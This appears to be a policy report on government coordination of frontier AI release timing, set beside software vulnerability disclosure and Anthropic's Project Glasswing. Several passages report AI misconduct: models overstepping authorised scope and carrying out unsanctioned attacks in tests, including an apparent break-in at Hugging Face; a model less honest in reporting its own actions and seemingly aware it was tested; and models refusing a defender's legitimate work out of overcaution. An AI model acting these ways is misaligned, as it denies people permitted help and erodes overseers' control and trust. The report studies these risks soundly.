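# Government coordination of the timing of frontier AI model releases

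## What a government could do about release dates, and why a delay might help

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and each customarily decides when to release its newest one to the public. In 2026 governments began to get involved in that decision. Much of their concern was computer security, because the newest models can find software flaws that nobody had noticed, which helps attackers as well as the people who repair software. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for early government access to models that officials designate. There is still dispute over how far officials should go beyond examining a model and what procedure should bind them.

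### How a model reaches the public

Release happens in steps. OpenAI's guide *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment (the company's own staff using the model for their work) and external deployment. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to pass an alignment evaluation before internal deployment. This evaluation tests whether the model keeps to what people have authorised it to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this requirement among the precautions for Astra and similar models.

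Outsiders, such as a government body, may then evaluate the model before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. They measure what the model can do in dangerous fields and look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around its safeguards. More time lets them design their own tests and rerun any that went wrong, but it also costs the company sales.

Trusted partners come next. These organisations receive a model before the public, usually to find and repair weaknesses. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and paying subscribers and software developers were due to follow "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A still smaller group, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, received access to the model's full cybersecurity abilities,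 but OpenAI declined to name the organisations (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026).

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few users first and to wider groups later. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) recommended this in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* because a small, trusted group may find unexpected weaknesses before bad actors can exploit them at scale. Companies also have commercial reasons to stage a release, so a slow rollout alone is weak evidence of caution. For example, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the limited start would give the company time to add computing capacity for a very large model.

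The paid version may also differ from the one that partners use. Astra's ordinary customers got a model that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, from Futurum Group, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most capable cybersecurity versions for vetted users. Anthropic's programme is Project Glasswing. A company can thus put a model on sale and still withhold one of its abilities, so the release date isn't necessarily when everything the model can do becomes available to the public.

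Some companies publish the model itself. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody can undo its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason when he postponed such a model in 2025. *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*, in The Hans India, quotes him as saying that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". A company that keeps a model on its own computers, by contrast, can watch for misuse and cut off access. Fist and colleagues add that people who have a copy of a model can retrain it cheaply to remove safeguards or bring out dangerous abilities. A government that wants a say over an open-weight model therefore has to act before the company releases it.

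### Who sets the date now

Companies decide when to release their models, mostly under their own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow such a policy, but lets each developer set its own thresholds.

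Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides whether to accept them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company may not deploy a model rated "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model rated "Critical" must have such safeguards during development too.

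Astra was the first model to reach the higher rating. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities and would expand its safety testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September.

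On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

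Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the outcome but objects that OpenAI reached it by a "seemingly unilateral" decision. The company had to disappoint customers a day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson argues that a firm under that pressure may choose differently next time, and that its competitors may choose differently now. OpenAI and Anthropic had already diverged. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced a pause in some of its model work, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on.

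The GPT-6.1 decision is some evidence against Jackson's gloomier premise, since a company did give up a launch at a real cost. It is little evidence that the company's judgement is reliable, and the earlier model, Astra, is more informative on that question. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". On 28 September, 25 days after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The two sets of tests differed, and Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so the institute's result does not settle how it behaves in ordinary use. Still, an outside examiner found a problem that the company's own summary gave no reason to expect, and the public learned of it after the release.

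### What officials could do

Government involvement can take six forms, here in rising order of force.

| Role | What officials do | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving notice | Learn that a model exists and when it is due | Everything about the release |
| Testing | Examine the model and report what they find | Whether to act on the findings |
| Advising | Recommend safeguards or a date | Whether to follow the advice |
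| Choosing early recipients | Say which agencies and firms get the model first | When everyone else gets it |
| Requesting delay | Ask the company to wait | Whether to agree |
| Ordering delay or withdrawal | Use a legal power to stop a release or take a model off the market | Whether to go to court |

These steps are less distinct in practice than they look in a table. A company has more reason to agree to a request from a government that also buys its products or controls its exports. Fist and colleagues proposed using purchasing power openly, by making safety practices a condition of government contracts. Choosing who receives a model early also fits awkwardly among the steps, because it determines who benefits from the wait but need not change the public release date.

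An order to withdraw a model also works only if somebody can switch the model off. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But a company cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model that are on other people's machines.

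### The argument for a head start

A company can delay a model because the model itself needs work, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or it can delay a model that works well to give other people time to fix the systems it could break. Governments have a stronger reason to step in for the second kind of delay, because the company doesn't own the hospitals, banks and utilities at risk, and they have no say in its decisions.

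Such a delay is meant to give defenders a head start, a period when they can use a capability before attackers have an equal one. Astra's tests illustrate what defenders might do with that time. During a single benchmark, the model found two unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. In another test, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer once the browser had opened one file. A partner with early access can use the same ability to find flaws in its own systems. Once the maintainer writes a repair and users install it, an attacker who later obtains an equal model cannot use that flaw against them. The delay helps only if flaws are repaired while it lasts, since otherwise the same attacks happen later.

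A model may find software flaws faster than maintainers can write and test fixes, and a fix doesn't protect anyone until users install it.

Rival models also limit how long a head start a delay can give. In the week of Astra's launch, Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models, so a long delay for one company's model might have left attackers with others of similar strength. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of cybersecurity ability and finds that the best open-weight one, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The gap may be narrower on other measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts one open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December, and another, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind.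 Barry's figure is more relevant to attacks on software, and it suggests that a head start would last roughly half a year at most, even if no closed rival catches up sooner.

Access could also leak. An attacker might steal a partner's login or the model's files, or bribe an employee. Each new recipient is one more place where this can happen.

### A worked example

An invented case shows how these limits interact. Suppose that officials delay a model by T days, that on each day there is a chance h that attackers gain access, and that defenders with the model make r more repairs a day than they would without it. The probability that access is still secure on day t is e^(−ht). Adding up that probability over the whole delay gives the expected head start in days:

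(1 − e^(−hT)) / h

If h is 0.02, a two per cent chance of a leak each day, and r is 10 extra repairs a day, a 30-day delay yields an expected head start of about 22.6 days and 226 extra repairs. A 90-day delay yields about 41.7 days and 417 repairs, so tripling the delay less than doubles the benefit. At this leak rate, the expected head start cannot exceed 1/h, or 50 days, however long the delay.

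If a rival releases an equal model on day 20, the expected head start falls to about 16.5 days, enough time for 165 repairs. Officials gain nothing by holding the first model back after day 20.

Adding partners can speed up repairs, but it also raises the risk of a leak. If twice as many recipients double the daily chance of a leak to 0.04, a 30-day delay yields only about 17.5 leak-free days on average. The new partners would have to raise the repair rate from 10 repairs a day to about 13 to make up for the added risk. A large software maker with thousands of its own flaws to fix might well do that, but a firm that wants the model mainly for prestige would not.

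The calculation assumes a constant leak risk and a constant repair rate, and both assumptions are doubtful. The leak risk may rise as more people learn about the model. Repairs may start slowly, while teams learn to use the model, and slow again once they have fixed the easy flaws. The calculation also treats every leak as a complete loss of the model, though a thief who has one stolen login for a few hours gets much less than a thief who has the model's files.

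It also leaves out the losses from delay. Until the release, everybody outside the chosen group, including defenders, goes without the model. If those excluded would have made 4 extra repairs a day with it (another invented figure), the 30-day delay nets about 106 repairs, because 120 of the 226 only replace what others would have done. The 90-day delay nets only about 57. With these numbers, the best delay is about 46 days. Counting the value lost to medicine, research or ordinary business would shorten it further.

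At least one defender has already had to do without the models it wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but they refused the work as too dangerous, so the company turned to an open-source Chinese model. Over-cautious safeguards caused the refusal, but a delayed release would also have left a defender without the model that day. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with some legitimate defensive work at first.

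### Three dangers

The arithmetic already includes the danger of a leak. A leak makes a delay counterproductive, because attackers then have the model while most defenders are still waiting for it.

Capture happens when the organisations that a public process regulates or favours steer it toward their own interests. A security firm that gets a model a month before its competitors can repair its own products and win its competitors' customers, so firms have a strong reason to lobby for early access. An AI company might press officials to examine a rival's model more strictly than its own.

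The third danger is politically motivated delay. An official who can delay a release can do so to punish a company that has displeased the government, or to keep a model from the public until after an election, and can cite security in either case. Outsiders will struggle to check that claim when the evidence is secret. They can still ask whether officials gave their reason before the delay began, whether a rival's equally capable model was treated the same way, and whether the delay ended once the repairs were done.

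## Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Security researchers have withheld dangerous findings for decades to give defenders time. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, and the details become public after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. This practice is the closest established precedent for delaying an AI model's release to help defenders, and economists and security researchers have measured some of its effects.

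### The procedure and its deadlines

The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, often with a small program that demonstrates it. The maker tries to reproduce the problem and, if it is real, writes and tests a repair. Any other makers that use the same code in their products receive notice under an embargo, an agreement to keep the information private until a set time, so that they can prepare their own updates. On the agreed date the makers release the repair, and a public catalogue lists the flaw under an identifying number.

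CERT/CC, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps when a researcher can't reach a software maker or when a flaw affects many makers. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case, contact the maker and begin to plan publication.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established standard. CERT/CC (2000) announced the rule on a security mailing list in nearly the same words.

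Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the maker finishes a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team publicly names the maker and the product, and gives the date the deadline expires, within about a week of reporting a flaw. The practice continues, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

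These deadlines expire automatically because the software's maker has a reason to stall. It pays for the repair, while its users bear most of the risk without knowing about it. If researchers negotiated every date, they would have to justify each refusal to wait another month. Under a fixed deadline, the maker knows the date from the start, and publication goes ahead unless somebody justifies an exception. The drawback is that some flaws become public before a repair exists.

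### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were design flaws in computer processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next, carries them out early and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work left traces in the processor's fast memory, and a malicious program could use those traces to recover passwords and other secrets. Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, while Meltdown affected mainly Intel's.

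Jann Horn of Project Zero sent the first report to the three companies on 1 June 2017. Other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology, found the flaws independently. The usual 90-day deadline would have fallen on 30 August, but the repair needed coordinated changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services, so Project Zero agreed to wait. The companies chose 9 January 2018 as the disclosure date, 222 days after the first report.

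Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers were among those who knew, but many smaller cloud companies did not. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard only in late December. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government.

The embargo broke because Linux developers work in public. Outsiders noticed them rushing through, with little explanation, a large change that would slow computers down. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote that his company's chips did not need the change, and his explanation pointed to the kind of early execution at fault. The Register, a technology news site, published an outline of the flaw on 2 January. Google and the other companies released the details the next day, six days earlier than planned.

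US authorities learned of the flaws from that publication. Intel said in letters to Congress, which Reuters reported in February 2018, that it had not told the government's computer emergency team earlier because it had no sign that attackers were using the flaws. CERT/CC had no time to prepare either. Its first notice advised people to replace their processors, but it soon advised installing updates instead.

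Nobody has documented an attack that used the flaws during those seven months, but the repairs were still not ready at the end of them. On 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing its first updates because they caused computers to restart unexpectedly. There was also a question of private advantage, because Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, had sold a large block of company shares in November 2017 under a trading plan he adopted after Intel received the first report. Intel said the sale had nothing to do with the flaws.

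### PHP2Shell

The programming language PHP runs on the servers of an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers repaired two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on such a server without logging in. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one of PHP's own developers saw the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024. Nobody had found a way to exploit it, and every possible repair risked breaking something else. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so work stalled and restarted for months, with no deadline from an outside researcher to force a choice. The Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

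The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026. The audit was done under an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models, as Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and another security firm, Wiz, reported another way to reach it on 24 August. The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. CERT/CC's standard disclosure deadline would have expired on 25 September, and Project Zero's on 9 November.

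Distribution took up part of that time. The maintainers publish source code, but most users get PHP from distributors, such as the makers of Linux systems. Volker Dusch, who worked on the repair, said in an interview with Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that distributors got the repair early so they could have packages ready. He said companies that filter web traffic, such as Cloudflare, also got advance notice so they could protect sites that were slow to update. Close to 100 vendors were working to the embargo, according to a Foundation board member quoted in Barnes (2026), *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*.

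Word of the flaw began to leak days before the planned date. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software supplier Chainguard, says that on 16 October one of the original researchers told his company that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and a frontier model with a basic prompt. On 17 October somebody tried to exploit the flaw on one of Amazon's decoy servers, and Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of it, according to a statement reproduced in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026).

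By 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers were circulating online. Calif had also published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread after it deleted the original, as Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. It says it could not have released the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it.

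Chainguard released its repaired software at 07:41 that morning. Anyone could then study it to work out the flaw, while most other users still had no repair. Lorenc defends the decision by citing reports of attacks, which he says justify early release under the usual guidelines. Nils Adermann, the board member, replies that attackers were only probing and that nobody had confirmed a working attack. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ended on that evidence would never last.

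His objection is sound, but the rules were vague enough to allow the dispute. CERT/CC may publish early on "significant evidence of current exploit". PHP reserved the right to do the same on evidence of "active exploitation", in a notice quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026). Neither phrase makes clear whether failed attempts count, or whether a single recipient may decide that they do. The members of an embargo could agree on both points before it starts.

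Many site owners shut down their sites as a precaution. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day. As of 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen a successful attack.

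Attackers later succeeded on a small scale. Tsai quotes a report of a confirmed break-in on a decoy server. Tsai also quotes findings from the security firm Dream, which on 25 October discovered traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to take full control of 25 servers, some in a network affiliated with the US government. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) puts the number at 24 firewalls in four countries.

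Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concludes that the embargo largely held and that luck helped. The flaws were hard to exploit on a busy server, where other visitors' requests disturb the conditions the attack needs. The low damage is therefore weak evidence that the embargo worked. If the attack had been easy, the five days between Chainguard's discovery and the public repair could have been very damaging. The embargo's clearest benefit was that many distributors and filtering companies had protections ready when the repair was published.

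Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be repaired, even after the release, Greig reports. On 19 November, PHP's maintainers had to correct an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

### Effects on repairs and attacks

Publishing flaws seems to make companies fix them faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) studied records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that published flaws. They estimated that disclosure made a software maker that had not yet released a fix nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For a maker with a 1% chance each day before disclosure, the expected wait would fall from 100 days to about 40. Makers also responded faster to severe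 flaws, and open-source makers were faster than the rest.

Their estimate concerns flaws that had already become public. The evidence on private deadlines is weaker. Schoen (2022), in *A walk through Project Zero metrics*, counted 376 flaws that the team reported under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. Makers fixed 351 of them, or 93%. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Schoen had no comparison group without deadlines, and makers may have become faster for other reasons.

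Publication also helps attackers. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched data from 11 million computers for attacks that began before a flaw was public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. That figure is the maximum from a sample of flaws that attackers already knew about, so it doesn't describe a typical disclosure.

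The effect of disclosure on attacks depends on whether a patch is released with it. Using records from decoy computers, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* that attacks jumped and then declined when a software maker released a patch for a flaw that had been secret. When the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks. Attackers can use a new patch to locate the flaw, so users who are slow to install it become easier targets.

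Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared full public disclosure with limited disclosure in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. Full disclosure brought the first attacks sooner and spread attacks to more targets, but it did not change their total volume. A period of limited disclosure therefore gave defenders more time to prepare before the first attacks.

How long a flaw is worth keeping secret depends on how soon somebody else will find it. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of them within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found much higher rates among more than 4,300 flaws. In Google's Android, somebody else found 20% of the flaws within 90 days. The two studies covered different kinds of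 flaws, and Ablon and Bogart's were probably harder to find.

Both estimates predate AI models that can search for flaws. With PHP2Shell, two teams reported the same flaw on the same day, and Chainguard found it in one night after a vague hint. The teams were all looking at the same software, so a new general rate can't be inferred from this case. But it is a reason to reconsider Project Zero's early notices, which tell the public which product has an unrepaired flaw. Schneier (2025) already had mixed feelings about these notices in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, and knowing the product's name now helps people find the flaw more than it did then.

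### Governments as recipients

Intel did not tell the US government about the Meltdown flaw before it became public, and CERT/CC's advice was worse as a result. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, took part in planning before the PHP release. Officials who know early can prepare warnings and protect their own systems. But many governments also break into computers, and unrepaired flaws help them do it.

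Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within 48 hours of learning of it. The rule also restricts publication before a fix is available and bars people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, and reported it to the software's maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

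Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of Hand* that the ministry shares the reports with the national emergency response team, whose partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. This is good evidence that an intelligence body can get the reports, but it doesn't show that the agency used any particular one. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) observed that groups based in China were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws and said the increase probably reflected the rule's first full year. This is a correlation, and Microsoft did not link individual attacks to individual reports to the ministry.

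The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maker about flaws that its own agencies find or buy. Under a charter published in November 2017, representatives of intelligence, military and civilian agencies weigh a flaw's value for spying or law enforcement against how widely people use the product and how much harm an attacker could do. The charter exempts some flaws that come with confidentiality agreements. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had kept secret in earlier years. It did not publish how many it kept secret.

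Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The National Security Agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, until someone stole EternalBlue, its program for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the program in April. In May, after the victims had had two months to install the patch, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals.

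The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers fewer flaws than the Chinese rule because manufacturers must report only those that attackers are actively using. They must send a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These duties began in September 2026, 21 months after the law entered into force, and manufacturers must comply with the rest of the law by December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. In 2023, more than 50 security experts objected in an open letter that dozens of agencies would hold a list of unrepaired flaws, which spies could misuse or steal. The final law lets the national team delay sharing a report in exceptional cases.

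Private early-notice programmes can also leak, and a government is sometimes suspected of receiving the information. Since 2008 Microsoft has run a programme that gives security companies details of flaws shortly before it publishes fixes. In 2012, after attack code leaked, it expelled a Chinese member of the programme, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In July 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, a day before the company released its first fixes.

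Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member of the programme had leaked the details. The timing fits a leak, but a researcher had demonstrated the attack at a contest in May, so others might have worked it out. The month after Bloomberg's report, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, and began sending them a written description instead. Microsoft could thus lower the risk of a leak without removing any member from the programme.

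### Where the analogy with models fails

The PHP embargo had a natural end because the maintainers and distributors could say when the repair was ready. A model has no single repair, because it can be used to find many flaws in products whose makers nobody can list in advance. Each flaw starts a separate round of reporting and repair, as with those found through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Officials who delay a model therefore have to base the end date on something else, such as when they expect a rival to release an equally capable one.

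The incentives also differ, because a disclosure deadline puts pressure on a software maker that would like more time, whereas an AI company usually wants to release its model. Officials and the organisations with early access may gain from waiting, so a deadline for a model would have to bind them. The studies of repair times provide little evidence on whether it would, since they measured how software makers respond to news of a particular flaw in their own product.

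Leaks are in one respect easier to contain for a model than for a software flaw. A sentence about a flaw may be enough for an attacker to find it, and the leak can't then be undone. News that a powerful model exists doesn't let anyone use it, and if someone steals an account with access to the model, the company can close the account.

Government access is a bigger problem with models than with flaw reports, because an agency can use a model to search for flaws itself, whereas a report tells it about only one flaw in one product. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process could cover flaws a US agency found this way, but it was not designed to decide who else should have the model, or when.

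PHP2Shell gives some support to both sides of the argument about delay. Chainguard's one-night discovery suggests that attackers with an equally strong model could find undisclosed flaws before developers fix them, which favours giving defenders a head start. But PHP's developers had known of the underlying problem since 2024 and made it their top priority only after outsiders with such models showed how dangerous it was.

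## An early release to defenders run by a company: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it had decided not to sell to the public. Instead, it gave the model to organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so they would have a head start in repairing flaws. Anthropic chose the members of this programme, Project Glasswing, itself and published enough figures for outsiders to check some of the results.

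### What the model could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a program for handling video, for 16 years. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. Maintainers had repaired these OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time of the announcement.

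Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, could already do some of this work. By February it had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*.

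The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, including a set in which a model has to break into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and also solved a second simulation that the first version had failed to solve.

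The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Most such networks belong to organisations that did not get the model, so Project Glasswing could help them only through updates to the software they use.

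### Who received it, and when the rest followed

Anthropic withheld the model because it had no safeguards that could reliably stop people from using it to attack software. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first and later release models as capable as Mythos widely, but it set no date. The wide release would wait until the safeguards were ready, whether or not the partners had finished their repairs by then.

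Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners. Seven were large technology companies: Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were two security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

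In late April the White House urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access, on national security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it called close collaboration with the US government and others. Officials evidently had a say in the programme, which Anthropic ran, but it isn't clear how much they changed it.

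The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations, but Anthropic declined to name the new ones, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

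On 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Its safeguards pass risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. It told Axios that internal and external testers had since examined Fable 5 and that the settings were deliberately cautious. The US government soon ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models.

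### Flaws found and repaired

Partners fixing their own software reported large gains. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes.

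The Mozilla comparison is the best evidence that the withheld model added something, although Mozilla may have put more work into the second search. Anthropic chose which examples to publish, and outsiders can't count what partners fix in private code, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*.

More is known about open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a dashboard of its own searches for flaws in it. The model first identifies possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each one, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the software's maintainer. Some maintainers choose to receive findings without this check. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from the dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026). The November figures come from the current dashboard, Anthropic (2026).

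| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, 2026) gives a much lower figure for repairs. It uses Anthropic's public ledger, which lists the status of each finding and marks 217 as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and 193 had yet to be sent. The remaining entries were 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

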